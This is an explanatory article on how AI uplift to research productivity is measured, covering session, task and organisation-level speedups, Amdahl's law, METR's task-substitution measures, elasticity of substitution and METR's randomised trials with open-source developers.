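# Measuring how AI assistance changes research productivity, by session, task and finished output

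## What is measured when AI is said to speed up research

AI uplift is the factor by which AI assistance increases the speed or output of work, compared with the same work done without AI. With an uplift of 2x, a programmer finishes a program in half the time, or writes twice as much in the same time. Researchers in many fields now use AI systems to write code, analyse data and draft text, and the companies that build these systems use them to develop the next ones. Those companies want to know how much faster this makes their research, as do AI forecasters. Many estimates appeared in 2026.

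Estimates of how much AI speeds up research range from under 2x to more than 10x. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a median gain of 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. Employees of the AI company Anthropic put their own gain at about 4x, and its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x for seven of METR's own staff. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, gave a figure of 1.77x for the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Much of the spread arises because these estimates measure different quantities. AI can change workers' sense of the value of their work, the number of lines of code, the hours saved on tasks handed to an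 AI, and the rate at which a company's models improve, each by a different factor.

### From a session to the pace of progress

The smallest unit that people commonly record is the session, one continuous stretch of work by a person with an AI tool, which usually leaves a transcript. A task is a unit of work with its own goal, such as fixing a bug or analysing one experiment. It may take several sessions, plus some work without AI. An artefact is a finished product of research that other people can use, such as a dataset, a paper, a proof, or code that a team has merged into its shared codebase.

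Artefacts make up a researcher's output, and the output of many researchers makes up an organisation's. The broadest measure is the pace of progress, meaning how fast a company's or field's results improve, which depends on computing power as well as on researchers. Each broader measure includes work and waiting that the narrower one leaves out. AI has usually sped up the added part less because, as METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) points out, people are more likely to use an AI model where it speeds them up more. Uplift therefore tends to shrink as the measure gets broader.

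In a hypothetical study with invented figures, a researcher designs an experiment, writes the code for it, runs it on shared computers, analyses the results and writes them up. Without AI, this takes 100 hours of work, 50 of them coding. With AI, the researcher finishes 40 hours' worth of the coding in sessions totalling 10 hours. The researcher still does the other 10 hours of coding manually and spends 5 hours checking the AI's code, so the coding now takes 25 hours. Nothing else gets faster, so the whole study takes 75 hours. The researcher works on it 5 hours a day and also spends 20 days waiting for the computers, so the calendar time falls from 40 days to 35.

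| What one measures | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI sessions | 40 hours | 10 hours | 4x |
| The coding task | 50 hours | 25 hours | 2x |
| The finished study, in working hours | 100 hours | 75 hours | 1.33x |
| The finished study, in calendar days | 40 days | 35 days | 1.14x |

Every row is correct, and a better AI would widen the gaps between the rows. If the AI sessions took no time, the session uplift would be infinite, but the study would still take 65 hours and 33 days, an uplift of 1.54x in hours and 1.21x in days.

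The researcher's yearly output also depends on whether they overlap studies. If they run them strictly one after another, they complete eight in 280 days instead of seven, which is 1.14x again. If they fill the waiting days with other studies, they are limited only by their own hours and gain 1.33x. For the organisation, the computers matter more. If all the researcher's colleagues also finish their code sooner, they join the same queue sooner, and five extra days of waiting per study would cancel the whole gain in calendar time.

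Kwa's estimate for Anthropic follows the same pattern with real inputs. He starts from the eightfold rise in code and assumes that researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. This gives an uplift of about 2.83x for the researcher. He then allows for the part of progress that comes from computing power and arrives at the 1.77x. The 8x, 2.8x and 1.8x all describe one company in one quarter, and each rests on more assumptions than the one before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

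The boundaries between the units are partly arbitrary. METR says economics has no canonical way to divide a person's time into tasks. In the invented study, an analyst who treated the 40 hours of delegated coding as its own task would report a task uplift of 4x, or about 2.7x after adding the 5 hours of checking to the 10 hours of sessions. The whole study takes 75 hours however the analyst divides it.

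### Baseline, output and counterfactual

The invented study specifies several things that published figures often leave open. Its baseline, or point of comparison, is the same researcher working without AI. Anthropic's code figure compares 2026 with the years 2021 to 2024, so it also reflects anything else that changed at the company in between. Other estimates compare today's AI with the AI of a few years ago, which gives a smaller number than comparing it with no AI.

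The measure of output matters as much. Researchers can measure the time a fixed piece of work takes, or the quantity, quality or value of the work done. In METR's survey, the same people estimated AI's effect on both speed and value, and the median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value. METR had expected a gap like this. A researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data in a fraction of the time it would have taken before, but the dashboard may do little for the project.

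When a productivity figure is given without a definition, readers can be unsure what it measures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what Anthropic meant by the 4x "productivity uplift" it published with its model Mythos Preview. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who worked four hours for every hour they work now. Kwa treats the 4x as a gain in output. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses it as evidence about the speed of coding alone.

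The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without AI, is the hardest part to determine. A baseline, such as a team's output in 2023, can come from records, but nobody can observe the counterfactual, because without AI people would have chosen different work. Epoch AI, a research institute, used language models to estimate how long AI-assisted software work would have taken an unassisted engineer. It cautions that the result is an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

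The same problem can arise in the invented study. Suppose that 10 of the 40 delegated hours went into a dashboard that the researcher would never have built by hand. The transcripts still show 40 hours of work done in 10, a session uplift of 4x. But the study would have taken 90 hours without AI, so its uplift falls from 1.33x to 1.2x. This drop can't be seen in the transcripts because they don't record what the researcher would have done on those days without the tool.

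### The AI R&D progress multiplier

A single multiplier is meant to express AI's whole effect on a researcher, a company or a field as one number. The best-known example comes from a forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. In early 2026 of the scenario, OpenBrain makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. *AI 2027* calls this an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5.

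The multiplier covers only improved algorithms, which are assumed to be about half of AI progress, and leaves out the gains from more computing power. It accounts for everything that affects the pace of algorithmic progress, including the time that experiments take to run. It measures speed relative to ordinary human research. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year under ordinary human research, and the multiplier then jumps to 100. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before diminishing returns and hard limits set in.

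*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the comparison more exactly. It compares the leading AI project under two conditions, one in which AI speeds up the work on algorithms and one in which the project may not use AI for that purpose. The project may not add much computing power in either condition. The multiplier is the number N for which N weeks without any AI newer than 2024 yield the same algorithmic progress as one week with it. In the condition without AI, researchers may still generate training data with a model or run experiments on one. The human workforce in both conditions follows the hiring trend expected if nobody automated research, so the multiplier does not apply to the staff a company really has. Because AI may lead a company to pursue different research, *Takeoff Forecast* asks the reader to collapse such differences into one dimension "for simplicity".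 This simplification hides the most, because it assumes an answer to the question of value that METR's survey shows to be difficult.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an AI that speeds up the coding part of research about 100 times would speed up algorithmic progress about 5 times, because people would still wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. They built the 5x from guesses about particular effects, such as 1.5x to 3x from concentrating computers on one urgent project at a time and 1.2x to 2x from catching bugs before they ruin an experiment. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, made a similar conversion for weaker AI, estimating that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might become a 15% gain in algorithmic progress because of limits on computing power.

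A late-2024 survey for the scenario asked four researchers at frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most advanced models, about the current multiplier on algorithmic progress. Their answers came to about 1.1x to 1.2x for their companies as a whole. Another researcher at such a company later gave a figure of 2x, which the survey team doubted. The sample was tiny, and the team suspected that at least two respondents had confused faster labour with faster progress. The team had defined the multiplier with care, but its baseline still changed between documents. The questionnaire asked about the speedup from AI newer than 2022, whereas the definition in the *Takeoff Forecast* removes only AI newer than 2024.

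### Why forecasters and companies want one number

A speedup multiplier is useful to forecasters because they can divide a time estimate by it. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long a step in AI development would take human researchers alone, then divide by the multiplier. One such step is from an AI that outperforms the best human coders to one that outperforms the best human AI researchers. Their median estimate, assuming the step takes any time at all, is that humans alone would need about four years. In their simulation, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during the step, which then takes about 0.3 years.

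Small errors in the multiplier become large errors in the forecast date. Lifland and Jurkovic found that their code had interpolated the multiplier incorrectly. Halfway between a starting value of 1.1 and a final value of 8.5, the code gave 3.06 instead of the 1.87 they had intended. The error moved their median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 update instead uses coding uplift, assumes that the excess over 1x grows exponentially, and estimates when the uplift will reach the level at which a company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2x at the time of writing, a doubling of the excess every 5 months and a finishing level of 20x, which give about 21 months. The same calculation gives about 13 months from a starting uplift of 4x, the staff survey's figure, and about 33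 months from 1.2x, the top of the range that the update takes from a METR trial with software developers. The choice of starting figure therefore changes the forecast for automated coding by more than a year and a half.

A single number is also convenient to ask forecasters about. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 generalist forecasters with strong records to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the probability that the rate of AI progress would more than triple.

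Companies also need a number to decide when their own AI has become a cause for alarm. Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold, and in April 2026 it judged the acceleration from AI to be "well short" of that. The threshold applies to the pace of progress, not to researchers' productivity. Kwa calculates that doubling the pace would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5x, so a company's staff could be three times as productive and the company would still be below the threshold. METR advises companies that track this to define the quantity carefully, to ask about value ahead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the staff who do the work.

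The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, which criticizes the 2025 forecast, proposes listing the activities in AI research and development and recording what share of them AI speeds up by 1.1x, 1.5x or 2x, rather than relying on a single total. It treats a modest gain that spreads to more and more activities as a sign that the forecast is on course, and a large gain confined to a few as a sign that it is too optimistic, though both patterns could produce the same overall multiplier today.

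## Why one speedup factor gives several answers

Combining the speedups on separate activities into one overall figure requires averaging them, and the wrong average can make a loss look like a large gain. Suppose a worker has two tasks that each take an hour without AI. With AI, one takes 6 minutes, a 10x speedup, and the other takes 2 hours, a 0.5x speedup. The mean of the two speedups is 5.25x, but the tasks together now take 2.1 hours instead of 2, so AI has made the worker slightly slower.

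### Averaging speedups

The mean is misleading because it gives both tasks equal weight, although the slow one takes up 95% of the worker's time with AI. Computer engineers had the same problem when they tried to summarize a machine's speed on several programs as one number. In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) compared imaginary computers on two programs of equal size. The first computer took 1 second for one program and 1,000 seconds for the other, while the second took 20 seconds for each. The first computer's mean speed was ten times the second's, but it took 25 times as long to finish both programs.

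Smith's solution is to add up the times and compare the totals. The harmonic mean of the speedups gives the same result if it weights each task by its original time. For the worker above, this mean is 2 / (1/10 + 1/0.5), or 0.95x.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, had recommended the geometric mean for results stated relative to a reference machine. For two numbers, this is the square root of their product. Its advantage is that the machines' relative scores stay the same whichever one is the reference. Smith objected that the answer was "consistently wrong" because it has no fixed relation to the time the programs take. For the worker, the geometric mean is 2.24x.

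So the same two tasks give 0.95x, 2.24x or 5.25x. If the worker has to do exactly these two tasks, only 0.95x is right. The higher figures describe a worker who can change how much of each task to do.

### Amdahl's law

For a fixed mix of work, adding up the times leads to a formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. If AI speeds up a share p of the original working time by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

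overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 8 times as fast. A 100-hour project then takes 50 hours for the half that AI does not touch and 6.25 hours for the other half. The total is 56.25 hours, an uplift of 1.78x. Even if the AI took no time, the project would still need 50 hours, so the uplift can never exceed 2x.

The share p must be the share of time the work took before AI. This is easy to get wrong because people usually know better how they spend their time now. In the example, the accelerated half has shrunk to 11% of the researcher's hours. An analyst who entered 11% into the formula would get 1.11x instead of 1.78x.

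Amdahl's law also assumes that people do the same work with the faster tool as they did without it. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, described three engineering programs at Sandia, an American research laboratory, in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to run on one processor at a time. Under Amdahl's law, a machine with 1,024 processors should have run them roughly 110 to 200 times as fast as a single processor. Gustafson's team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson attributed this to engineers giving a bigger machine a bigger problem. The speedup of about 1,000 means the enlarged problem would have taken about 1,000 times as long on one processor. Forecasters still disagree about whether Amdahl's law limits the progress of whole AI companies.

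### Uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

Researchers with AI also change what they work on. They do more of whatever has become cheap, which economists call task substitution. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR defines three measures that treat this change differently:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the mix of tasks people did before AI: the time that mix took without AI, divided by the time it would take with AI.
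- Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the mix people choose once they have AI: the time that mix would take without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. The mix can include work that people still do by hand.
- Uplift in value is the factor by which the total value of the work rises, allowing for the change in what people choose to do.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works 8 hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that take an hour each. AI then makes pull requests twice as fast to write but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

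The old mix took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, a 33% uplift on old tasks. The new mix takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a 50% uplift on new tasks. To calculate the uplift in value, METR supposes that a day's value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. That value rises from 4 to about 5.66, a 41% uplift.

In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. Under the same formula for value, an engineer does best by splitting the day evenly between documents and pull requests. Without AI, the engineer writes four documents and four-fifths of a pull request a day, and with AI, four of each. The three measures now differ by much more.

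| | Pull requests 2x as fast | Pull requests 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Daily output with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 hours / 6 hours = +33% | 8 hours / 4.8 hours = +67% |
| Uplift in value | 5.66 / 4 = +41% | 4 / 1.79 = +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 hours / 8 hours = +50% | 24 hours / 8 hours = +200% |

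In both examples, the three uplifts are the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means of the separate speedups. For speedups of 1x and 5x, these are 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x. The same would hold for the worker with one task at 10x and another at 0.5x if that worker had to use AI for both, spent an hour on each and valued the results as the engineer does. The uplift would then be 0.95x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 5.25x on new tasks.

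### Why value lies in between

The order of the three measures does not depend on METR's formula for value. In the first example, the engineer with AI can finish the old mix of work in 6 hours and spend the other 2 on more of the same mix, producing a third more of everything. If the engineer prefers a different plan, it must be worth at least as much, so the value of the day rises by at least 33%.

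A similar argument gives the upper limit. Four documents and eight pull requests would take 12 hours without AI, so in an 8-hour day the engineer could have done two-thirds of that mix. The engineer chose to write four of each instead, so the old day must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one. AI therefore raised the value by at most 50%.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's note, states the conditions for this proof. People must choose the best mix of tasks that fits into their time, and value must grow in proportion to the work done, so that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much.

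Economists proved the same result long ago for the cost of living. To measure inflation, a statistician prices the same basket of goods in two periods and has to choose which period's basket to use. As Diewert's *The Early History of Price Index Research* recounts, Laspeyres proposed the earlier period's basket in 1871, and Paasche the later period's in 1874. In 1924 Konüs introduced a "true" index, which compares the cost of reaching the same standard of living at the old and new prices. His paper appeared in English as Konus (1939), *The Problem of the True Index of the Cost of Living*. Cunningham and Whitfill treat the hours a task takes as its price and a person's working time as their income. The old and new mixes of tasks then correspond to the two baskets, and uplift in value corresponds to the true index.

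Price statisticians can also combine the two baskets with the Fisher ideal index, the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) discusses it among the "superlative" indexes. For the engineer whose pull requests became five times as fast, the geometric mean of 1.67x and 3x is 2.24x, exactly the uplift in value. This match depends on the simple formula for value, but the geometric mean is a reasonable estimate of the uplift in value if the two time measurements are not too far apart.

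If value does not scale, a researcher with twice as many effective hours might put most of the extra time into new ideas rather than run twice as many of the same experiments. The uplift in value then depends on whether we measure the time AI saves in reaching the old level of value or the new one. The uplift on old tasks is still a lower limit for the old level, and the uplift on new tasks is still an upper limit for the new level, but each figure is limited on only one side. Oulton (2009), in *How to Measure Living Standards and Productivity*, notes that the true price index can't be calculated directly in practice, because real indexes contain hundreds of components and the calculation needs too many parameters.

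### How easily one task replaces another

How close the uplift in value is to either limit depends on how well more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. In Kwa's examples, left and right shoes are complements, with an elasticity near zero, because extra left shoes are no use without right ones, and butter and margarine are substitutes, with a high elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly 1, people keep dividing their hours the same way when one task gets faster, as METR's engineer did.

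Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft by an economist at METR, gives a general formula for the uplift in value. With p and s as in Amdahl's law, and e for the elasticity:

uplift in value = ((1 − p) + p × s^(e − 1))^(1 / (e − 1))

At an elasticity of zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As the elasticity approaches 1, the uplift approaches s^p. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, people move all their time to the faster one, so the uplift is s. Cunningham applies the formula to a 5x speedup on 10% of a person's time, once with the 10% measured before the person had AI and once with it measured afterwards.

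| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the tasks took 10% of time before AI | Gain if the tasks take 10% of time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |
| Perfect substitutes | 400% | Not possible |

The columns run in opposite directions because tasks that take 10% of a person's time today could have taken very different shares before AI. If the tasks are perfect complements to the rest of the work, they must have taken about 36%, and the speedup freed many hours. If the elasticity is 2, they took only about 2%, and most of what the person now does with AI is extra work that seemed hardly worth doing before.

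Someone who knows the time shares before and after AI can work out the elasticity. If literature reviews became five times as fast and a researcher's share of time on them rose from 10% to 20%, the elasticity would be about 1.5. The uplift would be about 1.26x in value, 1.09x on old tasks and 1.8x on new tasks.

Few such measurements exist for research. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on how easily machinery replaces labour in the economy as a whole. In the example where AI speeds up half the work 8 times, this range gives an uplift in value of 2.2x to 2.4x, instead of the 1.78x from Amdahl's law. The ceiling, which is 2x under Amdahl's law, becomes 4x at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 8x at 0.67. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling. An elasticity of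 1 gives 2.83x, which is Kwa's figure for researchers at Anthropic.

Cunningham guesses that the work people do with AI is mostly a substitute for their other work, which suggests an elasticity above 1. Both views could be right, for different ways of dividing the work. Writing code and deciding which experiment to run probably complement each other, while a literature review written with AI may well replace another hour of reading.

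### Cadillac tasks

A constant elasticity describes behavior poorly when the time a task takes collapses, because people may start doing something they had never done. METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that a person does only because AI has made it quick. The name comes from Cunningham's comparison of AI to a change in which the price of a Cadillac falls to that of a Toyota. Many people would then drive a Cadillac, but it would be wrong to value their gain at the Cadillac's old price.

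Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and could run five optional checks on the week's results. Each check takes 20 hours by hand or 1 hour with AI, and is worth as much to the researcher as 2 hours of ordinary work. Without AI, the researcher skips the checks. With AI, the researcher runs all five and spends the other 35 hours on ordinary work. The week's work would have taken 135 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is about 3.4x. That work is worth as much as 45 hours of ordinary work, so the uplift in value is about 1.13x. The uplift on old tasks is exactly 1x, because AI does not speed up the ordinary work.

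This example gives the value of a check, but an outside observer would have to infer it from what the researcher did. The researcher ran the checks when they took 1 hour each but not when they took 20, so each was worth at least 1 hour of the researcher's time but less than 20. The uplift in value could therefore be anywhere from 1x to 3.4x. Kwa uses the lower limit in the same way. He estimates that most speedups on barely useful code are below 25x, so such code that would take an hour to write by hand must be at least 4% as valuable as an hour of ordinary coding. Examples of such work he has seen at METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

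Cunningham and Whitfill explain the gap with a demand curve, which shows how often a person would do a task depending on how long it takes. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the old time and the new one. An analyst who calculates the uplift on new tasks in effect assumes that the person would have done the task just as often without the speedup. If the person had never done it, this can overstate the gain by any factor.

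The paper gives the example of one of its authors, who began building personal apps with an AI coding agent once Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. The apps would once have taken months. Earlier AI tools had already made coding less work, but he had not built any such apps with them, which suggests that the apps were never worth much to him. He is doing more and enjoying the result, but he has not become hundreds of times as productive.

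Cunningham makes the same point about gold. If someone found a way to turn lead into gold and the price of gold fell by 99%, people who had spent almost nothing on gold would seem to gain almost nothing, measured by their old basket. If they then spent 1% of their income on things made of gold, those things would have cost their whole income at the old price, so their buying power would seem to have doubled, measured by their new basket. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much better off they are.

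Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. These tasks are also a problem for experiments. Some developers in one of METR's trials said they had attempted different kinds of task because they had AI agents (METR 2026). Cunningham proposes testing for this directly by asking people which tasks they would do with and without AI, or by adding an artificial delay to each task, such as a minute of filling in forms, and observing which tasks people drop.

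### When the order of the measures fails

The proof assumes that people know how much AI speeds them up, but they often don't. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI had cut their completion time by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. People who misjudge the effect of AI in this way may move their time towards the tasks where it helps least.

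They may also choose tasks for reasons other than output. Kwa lists convenience, fun and company policy, and suspects that the distortion grows as AI gets better. Suppose METR's engineer, who finishes pull requests twice as fast with AI, comes to enjoy writing documents with AI, though it saves no time on them, and now writes seven documents and two pull requests a day. That work takes 8 hours instead of the 9 it would take without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 1.13x, below the 1.33x on old tasks. The value of the day falls by about 6%, because the engineer now neglects the more useful work.

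Learning can have a similar effect even when the researcher makes no mistake. A researcher who spends a month learning to direct several AI agents may be slower that month and still be right to do it, because the gain comes later. A measurement taken then would show a low uplift on new tasks, because the researcher chose how to work based on the productivity they expected next year.

The arbitrary division of work into tasks causes a different kind of error. Suppose two of the engineer's four daily pull requests are routine and two are hard, and AI makes the routine ones 4 times as fast but doesn't speed up the hard ones. The true uplift on old tasks is 8 hours divided by 6.5, or 1.23x. An analyst who sees only the pull requests written with AI, and treats all pull requests as one task, would get 8 divided by 5, or 1.6x. If the engineer still divides the day the same way, and value again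 depends on each kind of work according to its hours, the uplift in value is 1.41x, so the analyst's supposed lower limit is too high. METR suspects an error of this kind in the productivity estimate that Anthropic made from conversations with its chatbot.

Finally, the value in these inequalities is whatever the person choosing the tasks wants to maximise, which may not be what their employer wants. METR therefore asked technical workers in its survey about the value of work to "you, your team or your leadership" rather than letting them judge by private preference. This makes the answers more useful to a company, but the company's gain may then not lie between the two measures of time, because employees may not choose tasks to maximise it.

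### The case for a single number

Smith expected people to keep using single numbers despite the objections, and thought that anyone who understood the workload could predict a computer's performance very accurately. For research with AI, Redwood Research suggests a number that doesn't require dividing the work into tasks. Based on Redwood's interpretation of Anthropic's 4x figure, it is how many times faster staff without AI would have to work, at everything they do, for the company to do equally well. Redwood calls this "serial labor acceleration".

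This question asks for the uplift in value, measured in time. Cunningham and Whitfill use a very similar definition for work whose value has no natural unit, dividing the time needed to reach a given level of value without AI by the time needed with AI. Nobody has to choose a basket of tasks or estimate an elasticity, because the person who answers takes both into account. A Cadillac task adds only what it is worth. The weakness is that the number depends entirely on the judgement of people who have to imagine how their company would work without AI.

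The question has to be precise, because similar questions have different answers. Redwood separately defines "current work acceleration" as how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI. This is close to the uplift on new tasks, and Cadillac tasks inflate it. One could also ask how many times more staff of the same quality the company would need without AI. Redwood considers multiplying staff much less useful than multiplying their speed by the same factor, so needing four times the staff indicates a smaller gain than needing the staff to work four times as fast.

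A speedup calculated from time records can also equal the uplift in value exactly, but only in special cases. If AI speeds up every task by the same factor, all the averages agree, and neither the mix of tasks nor the elasticity matters. If people keep doing tasks in the same proportions, the old and new mixes give the same figure, and the uplift in value, which lies between the two, must equal it. These are proportions of work done, not hours spent. METR's engineer spent four hours a day on pull requests before and after AI, but went from one pull request per document to two, so the mix of tasks changed.

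When a speedup is small, the elasticity barely affects the overall gain. Cunningham calculates that a 1.1x speedup on half of a person's time raises output by 4.8% to 5% for any elasticity from 0 to 2. This is an example of Hulten's theorem, by which the overall gain from a small change is roughly the speedup weighted by the share of time it applies to. That approximation was good enough when AI tools saved a few minutes here and there, but when a task has gone from a week to an hour, the overall gain depends largely on the elasticity.

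A single number is also sound when its author states what counts as value. If the aim is profit, revenue or a number of papers, Cunningham and Whitfill divide the total with AI by the total without it. Stating the measure also helps with company-level figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports two figures from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and staff with access to its strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The 1.9x figure has a stated measure and baseline, but the 12x figure comes from informal polls and interviews, where staff may have been estimating their speedup on old tasks, their speedup on new tasks, or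 the increase in the value of their work.

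## Randomised trials on single tasks

A person can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so a trial collects many tasks and randomly decides for each whether the person doing it may use AI. Because the assignment is random, the two groups of tasks are equally hard on average. The times in the group without AI therefore show roughly how long the other group's tasks would have taken without it, which transcripts can't show.

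If people list their tasks before a coin flip decides which ones allow AI, the work also stays the same. Being allowed AI can't lead them to add Cadillac tasks, because the list is already written. Each person works under both conditions, on the same projects and in the same months. The trial measures the time saved on a given list of tasks. This is uplift on old tasks if the list is what people would have done without AI, and closer to uplift on new tasks if they drew it up with AI in mind.

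### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the best-known trial, found that AI made experienced developers slower. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for 5 years on average. The average project had more than a million lines of code.

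Each developer listed real work to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split anything longer than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, then a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. When METR disallowed AI, they could use search engines but no generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including changes they made after a colleague's review. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

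METR estimated the effect with this regression:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast) + error

AI is 1 if METR allowed AI for the task and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's own estimate of how long the task would take without AI. The percentage change in time from allowing AI is e^b − 1, where b is the coefficient on AI. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is an uplift of 0.84x (1/1.19).

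The formula includes the forecast because it predicts much of the variation in how long tasks take, which makes the estimate of AI's effect more precise. Including it also corrects for chance differences between the two groups. The AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks, which developers forecast would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, and allowing for difficulty reduces it to 19%. Because the formula uses logarithms, every task counts equally, however long it took. If AI speeds up some tasks and slows others, the 19% is therefore a geometric mean of the separate effects, not the change in total hours.

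The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before the tasks they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to learn from experience because a developer never sees how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

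### Explanations for the slowdown

The developers were free not to use AI, so permission to use it could not have slowed them down if they had judged its effect correctly and cared only about speed. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism about AI as a likely cause of the slowdown. Some developers may also have accepted working more slowly because it was easier, since several said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

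The team considered 21 possible causes in all. They found evidence for five, unclear evidence for ten and evidence against six. Apart from over-optimism, the likely causes concern the setting:

- The developers knew their code very well. They lost more time to AI on tasks of a kind they had often done before.
- The projects were large and old, and developers reported that AI did worse in complex code.
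- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd line must stay because older software depends on it.

Screen recordings support this account. The team labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Waiting for the AI took only about 4% of their time, so faster models alone would not have closed the gap.

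Errors in the data are a less likely explanation. The slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings, compared with 24% from the reported times on the same tasks. It was 21% among developers who finished all their randomised tasks. A difference in the amount of work per task is harder to rule out, because developers wrote more code when they could use AI. However, those who thought AI had led them to do extra work lost less time than the others.

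Inexperience with Cursor could matter too. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, and the only one who reported more than 50 hours of experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks reduced the apparent gain to about zero. With 16 developers in the trial, a subgroup's result can depend on one person's answer to a questionnaire.

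Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think AI may help a good deal. The models tested are also far behind today's. The lasting result is the gap between people's estimates of their own speed and their measured speed.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

When the trial ended, one participant said they would probably not take part in another because they did not want to do half their work without AI. This reluctance had become common by the time METR repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025. METR brought back 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 others, who worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR reported the results in February 2026.

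| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. Because of what was missing from the data, METR nevertheless thinks the developers were faster with AI by early 2026, and by more than the table suggests.

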